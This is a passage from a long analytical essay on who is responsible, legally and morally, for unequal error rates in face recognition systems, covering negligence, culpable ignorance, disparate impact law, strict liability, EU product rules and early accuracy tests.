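This third category could change what victims receive. Congress has limited compensatory damages under Title VII to victims of intentional discrimination, so a worker who proves only disparate impact cannot get them. A worker who also proved carelessness would have a stronger argument for compensation. Ford, another American legal scholar, would read the whole statute as a duty on employers to avoid decisions that cause inequality, rather than as an individual's right against discrimination. He expects this to deter employers more effectively.

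Páez applies Oppenheimer's theory to employers that use software to select staff. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that it is nearly impossible to hold that someone should have foreseen an error by a system whose workings nobody can explain. Páez replies that by 2021 there was so much evidence of bias in hiring software that discrimination had become "foreseeable by default". He would therefore shift the burden of proof. A plaintiff would only have to show that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to present evidence of its efforts to avoid bias.

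Selbst's argument seems weaker for performance gaps in face recognition. Testers can measure a gap by running the software on photographs and counting the errors, without understanding how it produces its scores. Nobody could have predicted that the software would pick out Choudhury in particular, but tort law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. A speeding driver, for example, can be liable without having been able to know which pedestrian he would hit.

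Páez is less convincing on causation. He argues that the harm would probably not have occurred if the employer had checked the algorithm. But a check only reveals a gap, and someone still has to show that the employer could then have reduced it or used something better.

Páez is right that secrecy makes bias harder to foresee. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on CVs it had received over ten years, and the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The public learned of this only because someone inside the company told a reporter. Páez compares such secrecy to leaving failed early drug trials unpublished, which leads later researchers to underestimate the dangers of similar drugs. He wants companies to publish reports on their models, including the failures of earlier versions. An employer that ignored the published failures of similar models would then breach its duty.

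Oppenheimer and Páez are looking for a workable legal claim. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues more broadly that most people who discriminate, whether openly or through a neutral rule, are guilty of the same fault, negligence. She first defended this view in a 2010 article, *Discrimination as Negligence*, and returned to it in *Indirect Discrimination*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*. In a lecture described in Western Law's *Sophia Moreau Lectures on Discrimination and the Tort of Negligence* (2018), she added that discrimination wrongs the individual as well as the group, and that negligence is the personal wrong most like it, because in both someone behaves unreasonably towards another person's legitimate interests.

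One of Moreau's examples is an employer whose promotion test is much harder for some racial minorities to pass, although an equally good test exists that more of them would pass. One such employer knows about the alternative and cannot be bothered to switch. Another suspects there is one and avoids finding out. A third has never considered the problem, because he seldom thinks of minority employees as people who deserve promotion. Moreau holds that all three fail to see these employees as equals, because they do not consider the employees' interests worth a little trouble. She accepts that someone who acts from hatred commits a further wrong.

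The third employer most resembles the developer who never thought about skin tone, but Moreau attributes the employer's ignorance to a discreditable cause, while the cause of the developer's may have been innocent. Moreau has a separate category, "responsibility for cost", for people who took every reasonable step and still missed the problem. They must pay to put things right, but they are not culpable. She thinks such people are rare, since most employers know the history of exclusion and already have much of the relevant information, and she calls the idea that there are many of them a "convenient fiction". Her view is plausible for employers, who can count who passes their tests, but less obviously true of early developers of face recognition, who may have had no figures by skin tone unless they produced them.

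Moreau also considers an objection she expects from philosophers such as John Gardner and Richard Arneson, that ignoring someone's interests is negligent only if one was obliged to give them weight. The objection is weak when applied to the police, who plainly owe the public equal treatment. It is stronger when applied to a private company, though even a company has an ordinary duty not to get people arrested through carelessness.

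In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many legal rules make liability depend on intention. AI programs have no intentions, so a company might escape liability by giving a program a task that an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin would hold programs to objective standards, which in practice means applying those standards to the people who design, deploy and use the programs. Courts could presume that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

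Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright. American law excuses many honest mistakes about public figures because the fear of being sued might silence people. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would treat its false statements more like defects in a product. By the same reasoning, the police should owe a suspect at least as much care when software identifies him as when an officer does.

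These proposals can lead to different verdicts on the same developer. Under Pasquale's, she can be liable for bad data without a finding that she discriminated. For Oppenheimer, the unequal effect is the harm she had to guard against, so reducing the overall number of errors would not be enough if she left the gap between groups alone. Moreau would also ask whether she gave due weight to the people affected. Under a presumption that people intend foreseeable consequences, which Ayres and Balkin mention as one option, many gaps caused by carelessness would count as intentional. That presumption is close to the inference that the Supreme Court refused to treat as proof in *Feeney*.

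### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance normally excuses. A nurse who unknowingly gives a patient a poisoned drug has killed the patient but is not to blame. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses cases where the excuse seems to fail. In one of them, a doctor treats a premature baby with so much oxygen that it damages the baby's eyes. He did not know of the danger, but a medical journal had recently described it and he had not read the issue.

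Smith divides such cases into a benighting act, which is the failure to find out, and the wrongful act that the person later commits unwittingly. For the developer, the first might be deciding to leave skin tone out of the test plan, and the second would be releasing the product. Tracing blame back to the first act excuses a developer who had no earlier chance to learn of the gap. It also makes the developer's blame depend on how likely harm seemed at the time of the first act, when an arrest may have looked very remote. Smith found it hard to explain why the doctor deserves blame for the second act as well as the first, since another doctor may have skipped the same journal and never met such a baby.

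Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen used the idea of tracing to argue that blame for negligence is seldom justified. Suppose the developer released the product without knowing about the gap. On their account, she is to blame for the release only if she is to blame for her ignorance, and she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier blameworthy failure. Perhaps she failed to read the published tests. But if it did not occur to her that she ought to read them, that failure also came from ignorance, and we must ask whether she is to blame for that ignorance. The regress stops only at a moment when she knowingly failed to do something she ought to have done.

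She is to blame for what followed if she once thought "I really should check this on darker skin" and put it off, but not if the thought never occurred to her. Zimmerman concluded in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that culpable ignorance is much less common than people suppose. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Rosen added that we can hardly ever tell whether a wrongdoer acted against her own better judgement, so we should hardly ever be confident in blaming anyone. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan take a similar position on criminal law in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), arguing that the state should not punish negligence because a person cannot choose to attend to a risk she has not noticed.

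George Sher replied in *Who Knew?* (2009) that people can be responsible for wrongs they are unaware of committing. In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a moment, but gets caught up in a long dispute with the staff and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Most people blame her, although she never decided to neglect it. Sher argues that a person can be responsible for an unwitting wrong if she had evidence that it was wrong, should have recognised this by a standard that applied to her, and failed to do so because of her own attitudes, dispositions and traits. A sceptic can still ask why such a lapse is blameworthy when it may come from a harmless trait, as when Alessandra forgets the dog because she is absorbed in her children's troubles.

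The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier argued that responsibility depends on whether a person had the normal capacity to think about the risk and a fair opportunity to use it. On this account, "I just didn't think" is no excuse, because failing to think is the fault. William FitzPatrick, answering Rosen in 2008, argued that the regress can also end in a vice, such as overconfidence or a lack of curiosity, if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. A developer who never checks her product because she is sure it is excellent would be an example.

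The sceptics' argument is more persuasive for an individual who did not think of a risk than for a company, which can write a test plan instead of relying on someone to think of the risk in time. Whoever approves the plan usually knows that it is meant to find faults nobody has thought of yet. The regress may therefore end quite quickly, with a manager who signed the plan knowing it was thin. Where it does not, the law can place the duty on the company itself. Pasquale draws on a 1991 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes its patients safe equipment and proper oversight of everyone who practises there. He suggests that AI companies owe similar care in choosing their data, and that the hospital's duty of oversight raises similar questions about systems released from the laboratory.

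The sceptics' conclusion is about blame. A court can order a company to compensate someone without deciding that anyone there was a bad person, and Moreau's responsibility for cost would still apply even if Rosen were right.

### A formula for blameworthiness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines blameworthiness as a number between 0 and 1. The number depends on how much the agent's action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an available alternative, and on how burdensome that alternative would have been. It does not depend on what the agent intended.

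Let *a* be the action taken, *a′* an alternative and φ the bad outcome, and let Pr([A = *a*]φ) be the probability that doing *a* results in φ. The first step is to calculate the difference the choice made:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A = a]φ) − Pr([A = a′]φ))

The second step reduces this figure if the alternative was more costly. If *c* is the expected cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

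db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across the available alternatives. Whoever makes the judgement has to choose *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. If *N* is large, cost hardly counts as an excuse. In one of the paper's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction made all the difference to Tom's death, so δ is 1, but if *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

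In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a face recognition system without testing it on dark-skinned faces. She could have tested and retrained it first at a cost of 20 units, while releasing it at once costs nothing extra. The bad outcome φ is that, within a year, police arrest at least one dark-skinned person because of a false match. She believes the system works equally well on everyone, so she thinks retraining would change nothing, but the evidence available to her pointed to a large gap in accuracy that retraining would have closed. *N* is 100.

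| | Her actual beliefs | The beliefs she should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of φ if she releases at once | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Probability of φ if she tests and retrains first | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difference, δ | 0 | 0.35 |
| Reduction for cost, (100 − 20)/100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 0.28 |

The software and the developer's conduct are the same in both columns, but she is blameless in the first, which uses her own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think an agent's own beliefs are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may believe a drug is safe because he never read the warnings sent to him. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had after reading the warnings. But the formula can be used with any probabilities, so it cannot settle the dispute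 between Rosen and Sher, and a sceptic about negligence will use the first column.

To use the second column, we must decide what the developer should have known. Suppose the published tests showed only that half of comparable products had such a gap. Someone who had read them would put the probability of an arrest after an immediate release at 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, and the developer's blameworthiness would drop to 0.14. She might have needed to test her own product to justify the figure of 0.40, and she skipped that test. The choice of *N* also matters a good deal, since an *N* of 25 changes the 0.28 in the table to 0.07.

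A developer who knew all about the gap and released the product anyway would also score 0.28, because her actual beliefs would be the ones in the second column. The formula measures how much avoidable risk a person created, as judged from the chosen set of beliefs. Anyone who thinks that foreseeing a harm is worse than failing to foresee it has to add that judgement separately.

### Losses that tort law does not cover, and an unsettled standard

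Even a clearly careless developer may not be liable in negligence. Courts readily compensate physical injury and property damage, but often refuse claims for purely financial loss, or for humiliation and distress without a physical injury or psychiatric illness. They worry that such losses are hard to measure and can affect so many people that liability would be out of proportion to the fault. Much of the harm from a performance gap falls into these categories. A man held for several hours may have no physical injury, and a traveller whom an airport gate repeatedly fails to recognise suffers a small indignity each time.

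Other claims cover some of these losses. False imprisonment requires no physical injury, but the claim is normally against the people who detained the man, not the developer. In the United Kingdom, data protection law allows compensation for distress, and courts can award damages for injured feelings under the Equality Act. Legal systems in continental Europe are generally more willing to compensate purely moral harm, though many require it to be serious. Discrimination law already counts unequal treatment as an injury, whereas someone suing in tort has to prove a different one. This is a reason to prefer Oppenheimer's approach, which brings negligence into discrimination law, to relying on tort law alone.

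What a reasonable developer does is also unsettled. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi asks whether the law should hold people who build AI models to a professional standard of care, as it does doctors. He finds little agreement on what their duties are and no legal framework for resolving the disagreement. The choice of standard could decide a case about a performance gap. In medical malpractice, the prevailing rule is that doctors' customary practice largely determines what the law requires. If courts treated developers the same way, and few developers at the time reported errors by skin tone, a developer who had not done so would probably win. In ordinary negligence, custom is only evidence, and a court can find that a whole industry was careless. An American appeals court did so in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although hardly any tugs had them.

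Court rulings could in time make the standard clearer, but Pasquale expects most disputes to end in settlements that give other companies no guidance. He therefore wants regulators to set data standards that judges can use. Medical privacy law provides a precedent. The federal rules give patients no right to sue, but several state courts have accepted them as evidence of how carefully a hospital should treat patients' records. Courts in Kentucky and Ohio, however, have declined to treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself.

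Whether a developer was careful is easier to judge for face recognition than for most AI products, because NIST publishes error rates for different groups and there is an international standard for measuring them. A court could reasonably ask whether a developer had used either. It would still have to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups a careful developer may leave.

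## The view that unequal results are enough

Alvi Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody, and he would have done so even if everyone who built the software had been careful. People who judge responsibility by outcome start from losses like his. They think anyone who relies on a system with a performance gap must justify the gap or stop using the system.

Under this view, an injured person doesn't have to search through the company's emails and test plans, since a tester can often measure error rates without the company's help. Developers also gain nothing by not knowing about a gap in error rates, because a developer who never tested for it is as responsible as one who did.

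The view takes two forms in law. Discrimination law compares groups and requires a justification for unequal effects. Strict liability does not depend on a comparison, so it would apply to a false match even if the software misidentified people in every group equally often.

### *Griggs* and the burden of justification

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, had long reserved its better jobs for white workers. It later required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for those jobs. Black residents had attended inferior segregated schools, and in 1960, 12% of the state's Black men had finished high school, compared with 34% of its white men. An appeals court found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the cost of high school training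 for employees who had not finished high school.

The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the Black employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure the ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and employees who met neither requirement were doing the work well. Burger added that the statute, Title VII, does not guarantee anyone a job and that employers may use tests that measure what a job needs.

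Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how the burden of proof moves between the two sides. In a hypothetical example of this process, a delivery company makes its employees verify their faces by phone before each shift, and the software rejects 6% of genuine attempts by dark-skinned couriers but 1% of those by light-skinned couriers.

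A courier who sues must first show a significant disparity and identify the practice that causes it. If nobody can separate the parts of a process for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, which helps the courier when the process is a neural network. The company must then show that the check is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might argue that the check stops people from lending their accounts to unvetted strangers. The courier can still win by showing that the company refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need, such as a rival product with a smaller gap or a quick video call after a failed attempt.

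The courier has a stronger case in one way than the employees in *Griggs*. Those employees did lack diplomas, and an employer can at least argue that schooling matters. The company learns nothing about the courier from a false rejection and gains nothing by it. It can therefore defend only the system as a whole, by arguing that it could not get the benefits without these errors, and the case will probably depend on whether a better alternative existed.

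### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

Britain adopted the idea in the 1970s under the name indirect discrimination. A claimant under the Equality Act 2010 must show that a practice applied to everyone puts people of his race, including him, at a particular disadvantage. The defendant must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act covers public functions as well as employment, so a man arrested after a false match can sue a police force under it. Title VII would not help him because it covers only employment.

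*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion test that Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed at about 40% of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why if they could show that the test put them at a disadvantage. By the same reasoning, someone challenging a face recognition system would not have to explain how the network produces its unequal scores. Lady Hale added that there is no shame in having to justify a practice, because there may be good reasons for it.

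The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 contains a similar rule for employment, education, housing and services, though it is doubtful how much police work it covers. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but said the practice would be unlawful if a less burdensome measure could prevent tampering, or if the disadvantage to residents was out of proportion to the aim.

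This last condition makes the European test more demanding than the American one. Under Title VII, an employer that proves business necessity wins unless the claimant finds a suitable alternative. In Britain and the EU, the defendant must justify its choice of means, and it can lose even if no equally effective alternative exists, because the harm may be too great for the benefit.

Intent still matters when courts decide on remedies. An English county court that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards damages, and American workers who prove only disparate impact cannot get compensatory damages. Both rules fit the view that an unjustified gap in results is enough to require a change of practice, even if it doesn't justify condemning anyone.

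### Choosing the measure

Anyone who judges by outcome has to choose a measure, and the choice can decide the case. In 1978 US agencies published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb that the agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A test that 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants pass would fall below that threshold, since 42/60 is 0.7.

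In a test of British police software, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Applying the rule to these rates gives a strange result.

| Measure | White | Black | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that wrongly flag someone | 0.04% | 5.5% | About 137 to 1 |
| Searches that wrongly flag nobody | 99.96% | 94.5% | Ratio of about 0.95 |
| Wrongful flags in 10,000 searches | 4 | 550 | 546 more |

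The four-fifths rule compares the shares of each group that get the good outcome, which here is a search that wrongly flags nobody. The ratio is 94.5/99.96, or about 0.95, so the system passes comfortably even though the error rates differ by a factor of about 137. When a bad outcome is rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids it, so the ratio stays close to 1. With the white error rate at 0.04%, the Black error rate would have to exceed 20%, or about 500 times as much, before the system failed.

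A good lawyer would look beyond the four-fifths rule, because the guidelines accept that a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. But a company could easily advertise that its product "meets the four-fifths rule" while hiding a very large gap between groups.

The ratio of error rates can mislead as well. Rates of 1 and 137 in a billion have the same ratio as the rates in the table, but at those rates a force that ran 10,000 searches would hardly ever wrong anybody. The ratio can also rise when a change helps both groups. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the second group's scores were half a standard deviation higher, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations produces about 102 false matches per 100 million comparisons in the first group and 1,069 in the second. Raising the threshold to 5.5 reduces these to about 2 and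 29. The ratio rises from 10.5 to 15, even though the second group has over a thousand fewer false matches. A court should therefore ask how many additional people a gap harms, as well as how large the ratio is.

### Why the party in control might have to pay

The best-known argument for strict liability comes from a 1944 case in California's highest court. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was injured when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand. She won under ordinary negligence rules, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the manufacturer should pay even without proof of carelessness. He reasoned that a manufacturer can guard against hazards that customers cannot, and can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its buyers, whereas the whole loss might overwhelm one injured person. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi developed the point about prevention into the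 principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

A man whose old mugshot is in a police gallery can do almost nothing to avoid a false match. The developer can improve the software, and the police can raise the match threshold, delete old photographs or check candidates more carefully. Both can also buy insurance. Unless one of them compensates him, he bears the harm from a false match by a system that exists for everyone's benefit.

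Strict liability also affects how often people use a risky system, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Suppose an extra search is worth £50 to a careful police force and causes an average of £80 of harm to people it wrongly implicates. Under a negligence rule, the force pays nothing for that harm because it was careful, so it runs the search. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the £80, so it would not run the search.

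This argument, though, is mostly about the total harm, not how it is distributed. If every wrongful arrest costs the developer the same amount, the group with the most errors accounts for the most damages, and the developer has good reason to work on those errors first. But courts base damages partly on lost earnings, so errors that fall mainly on low-paid people cost less, and a company could find it profitable to leave a gap in error rates unfixed.

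### Responsibility without blame

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who contribute to an injustice without meaning to still bear responsibility, even though blaming them is often out of place. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she wrote that it is inappropriate to blame people for harms they cause without knowing it, but that others can still ask them to examine their conduct and change it.

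In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes an invented single mother, Sandy, who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from work, so she spends her savings on a car, but then she cannot pay the deposit on a new flat and faces homelessness. Each landlord and agent she meets follows the normal rules, and some are kind to her. Young calls this structural injustice, and argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help to sustain it shares a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it. How much a person should do depends on her power, how much she benefits, her interest in change, and her ability to act jointly with others. Young keeps the usual rules of liability for people who are at fault.

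A performance gap can arise in the same way. Researchers reuse a convenient collection of photographs, a developer trains on it, and a ministry buys the product with the best overall score, all following normal practice. Young's theory gives all of them a reason to act before anyone has proved who was careless. It is much less useful to Choudhury, who wants to know who will compensate him. Martha Nussbaum also objected in her foreword to the book that someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing for years eventually seems to deserve blame, so responsibility and blame cannot stay separate indefinitely.

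### Equality before the law

Gentzel (2021), in *Biased Face Recognition Technology Used by Government*, argues that police use of biased face recognition is incompatible with classical liberalism, which requires the government to treat all individuals equally before the law. In his argument, a government that takes part in unjustified bias fails to meet this requirement, and police do so when they use the technology.

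Gentzel uses "unjustified bias" to mean favouring or disfavouring a group without a morally relevant reason. Children under 12, for instance, are less likely than older patients to receive a lung transplant, but this is justified because adult lungs do not fit in their chests.

Gentzel considers the objection that the police do not intend the bias. He answers with the cross-race effect, the well-documented finding that people are worse at telling apart faces of another race. If police rely heavily on eyewitnesses, more innocent people of some races may go to prison. Nobody intends this, yet Gentzel thinks it is plainly a failure to treat citizens equally. He answers the objection that private companies are responsible by imagining a firm that sells drug-detection dogs to the police. A training mistake leads the dogs to associate the smell of drugs with Black and Hispanic motorists, so police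 who use the dogs search those motorists more often. Gentzel holds that the government has then treated them unequally, whoever trained the dogs.

The dog example is persuasive about the government's role, but Gentzel's claim that no morally relevant reason supports using the software is weaker. He rightly says that a flaw in the training data explains the gap without justifying it. But a police chief would instead argue that the system catches dangerous people, some of whom prey on dark-skinned victims. Both *Griggs* and the Equality Act allow a defendant to offer that kind of justification, and Gentzel does not weigh it. His own example also suggests comparing the software with eyewitnesses, which he does not do. If police gave up the software and relied more on eyewitnesses of another race, innocent dark-skinned suspects might be no safer.

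Some of Gentzel's evidence comes from tests of face analysis, not facial recognition. He does not claim to have shown that using biased systems is always immoral. He recommends that policymakers consider suspending their use until developers have removed the bias.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He directed all agencies to give its enforcement a low priority and told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations on discriminatory effects, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). Title VI covers recipients of federal money.

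The Justice Department, which funds many police forces, removed the effects rule from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the health department. Since *Sandoval*, only federal agencies had been able to enforce such regulations. After the Justice Department's repeal, a person arrested on a false match can no longer hope that the department will use Title VI against an unintended gap in accuracy.

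Employment law is less settled. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's reading of disparate impact is unconstitutional. The office objected that the EEOC's guidelines hold employers liable for effects alone and push them to take race into account. Knappenberger reports that the office would apply the doctrine only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. On this reading, unequal results are only evidence of a hidden purpose, so responsibility again depends on intent.

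Two law professors, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, reply that the office has misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute. Legal Theory Blog summarizes their essay in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The office's worry about race-based decisions would have some merit if a developer set a separate threshold for each race. It is a weak objection to training the software on a wider range of faces, because that doesn't involve deciding anything about an individual based on race.

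The opinion did not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that people can still bring private claims and claims under state law, so the courier could still sue her employer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its hiring guidelines, so the four-fifths rule may not last much longer.

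State law matters most to someone suing the police. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local government bodies over methods that have a discriminatory effect. Even these laws may face a challenge. The National Association of Realtors notes that Trump's order also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides them.

### The new European product rules

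The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends liability without fault to software, but only for certain kinds of damage. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

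Several of these rules would help a person arrested on a false match. The developer could not escape liability merely by printing a warning or by showing that careless officers contributed to the harm. If the developer failed to disclose required evidence, the court would presume a defect. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the claimant would only have to show that a defect or causal link was likely.

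Most claims about a performance gap would nevertheless fail because the directive does not cover the kind of damage involved. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. Its preamble says that discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss should not trigger liability by themselves. Ten hours in a cell would not be enough, although a diagnosed psychiatric illness resulting from them could be. The gap might then help to prove that the product was defective.

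A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but the test is harder on the developer than ordinary negligence. An accuracy gap that testers can find by running photographs through the software will seldom qualify as undiscoverable.

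The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including discrimination claims where national law provides compensation for discrimination. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. British claimants such as Choudhury cannot rely on either directive.

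### Equal errors, levelling down and useful systems

Critics object that no face recognition system has equal error rates for every group. Testers can divide people by ancestry, sex and age, and with enough photographs they will find a statistically significant difference somewhere. If unequal error rates were enough to make a system unlawful, every system would be unlawful, and so would eyewitness identification, which also has unequal error rates.

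Disparate impact does not go that far. It requires a justification for unequal results, and a small gap that no available product avoids should be easy to justify. Companies can compare their product with the best alternative rather than with a perfect one. But this loses some of the simplicity that made the outcome view attractive, because judging which alternatives were available involves much the same evidence as judging whether a developer took reasonable care.

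A developer could close the gap in the table without helping anyone, by adding random errors until searches for white people also went wrong 5.5% of the time. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It also happens in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many technical methods for making software fair achieve equality partly by worsening results for the group that was doing better.

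The sensible response is to reduce errors for the worst-served group. Levelling down, or raising other groups' error rates to match, would not help a claimant under *Griggs*, because an alternative that makes the system worse would not meet the employer's needs. There is still some case for sharing burdens. Justice Robert Jackson argued in a 1949 case that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority. If white voters faced a 5.5% error rate, ministers would probably withdraw the software quickly. That is a reason to ask whether officials would accept the rate for everyone, but it cannot justify deliberately creating false suspects.

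Finally, liability without fault may stop companies from offering useful systems. Stanciuc reports that in the European debate, the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak replied that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Supporters of strict liability can say that a company can afford to pay for the harms its system causes if the benefits exceed them, and that a company that can't pay should probably stop offering the system.

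This reply works better for a phone charger than for a police search, because a manufacturer earns money from its chargers but a police force earns nothing from solving a burglary. If the force has to pay for every false arrest while the public gets the benefits, it may abandon searches that are worth running. A government could avoid this by using general taxation to compensate people who are falsely arrested. The developer would then have less reason to reduce the errors, unless the government could recover the money from it.

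## What tests of commercial systems have found, and when the gap became foreseeable

Whether a developer was negligent depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected when she released her product, so the dates of the published tests matter as much as their results. Recent tests also matter because a company that has to justify a performance gap will usually argue that nobody sells a better product, and these tests show whether that is true.

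### The first warnings, 2002 to 2012

In 2002 NIST tested commercial algorithms on roughly 120,000 images and found women harder to recognise than men, and younger people harder than older ones. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, believe this was the first evidence that the accuracy of facial recognition depends on who is in the picture. In NIST's 2006 competition, algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces, and Western algorithms did better on white ones.

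*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) examined that result more closely, testing whether software shows the cross-race effect that psychologists had long observed in people. The study took 13 algorithms from the 2006 competition and combined the scores of the five from China, Japan and Korea, and separately those of the eight from France, Germany and the United States. Each combination then compared about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of white faces. One photograph in each pair had controlled lighting, and the other was taken somewhere like a corridor. At the low false match rates that security systems need, each combination was more accurate on the faces of its own region.

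A second experiment compared the two combinations with 26 students on 80 pairs of faces, and measured accuracy across all thresholds instead of only the strict ones. This time both combinations were more accurate on white faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western one. So which group looks easier to recognise can depend on the threshold. The software's accuracy also varied more with the race of the faces than the students' did.

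The study included no Black faces, so it had no figures on dark skin, but it gave a developer who read it in 2011 good reason to get some. Phillips and colleagues wrote of a "pressing need" to test algorithms on faces that match the population the algorithms will be used on. *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2011) showed that measured accuracy differs substantially with the race of the strangers paired in the test. A developer who pairs strangers at random will mostly compare people who don't look alike, which makes her false match rate look lower than it is.

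Klare and colleagues supplied the missing figures a year later. They used mugshots from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, with two photographs each of about 8,000 Black and 8,000 white people. They tested three commercial products, from Cognitec, PittPatt and Neurotechnology, and an algorithm of their own whose training they could control. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each algorithm recognised when its false match rate was 0.1%.

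| Algorithm | Black faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product A | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Commercial product B | 81.3% | 89.0% |
| Commercial product C | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Researchers' own, trained on all groups equally | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Researchers' own, trained only on Black faces | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Researchers' own, trained only on white faces | 75.4% | 84.5% |

The best commercial product missed 11.3% of the Black pairs, about twice the 5.6% it missed among the white pairs. The paper does not identify which company made which product, but all three were least accurate on Black faces. That includes the product from Cognitec, whose software matched Choudhury to the burglar more than a decade later.

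The finding did not surprise specialists. In *FR Demographics*, a set of slides for a conference talk, Klare, Klontz and Burge (2012) wrote that their first objective was to "confirm previous biases reported" in commercial algorithms, and they cited NIST's tests of 2002 and 2010.

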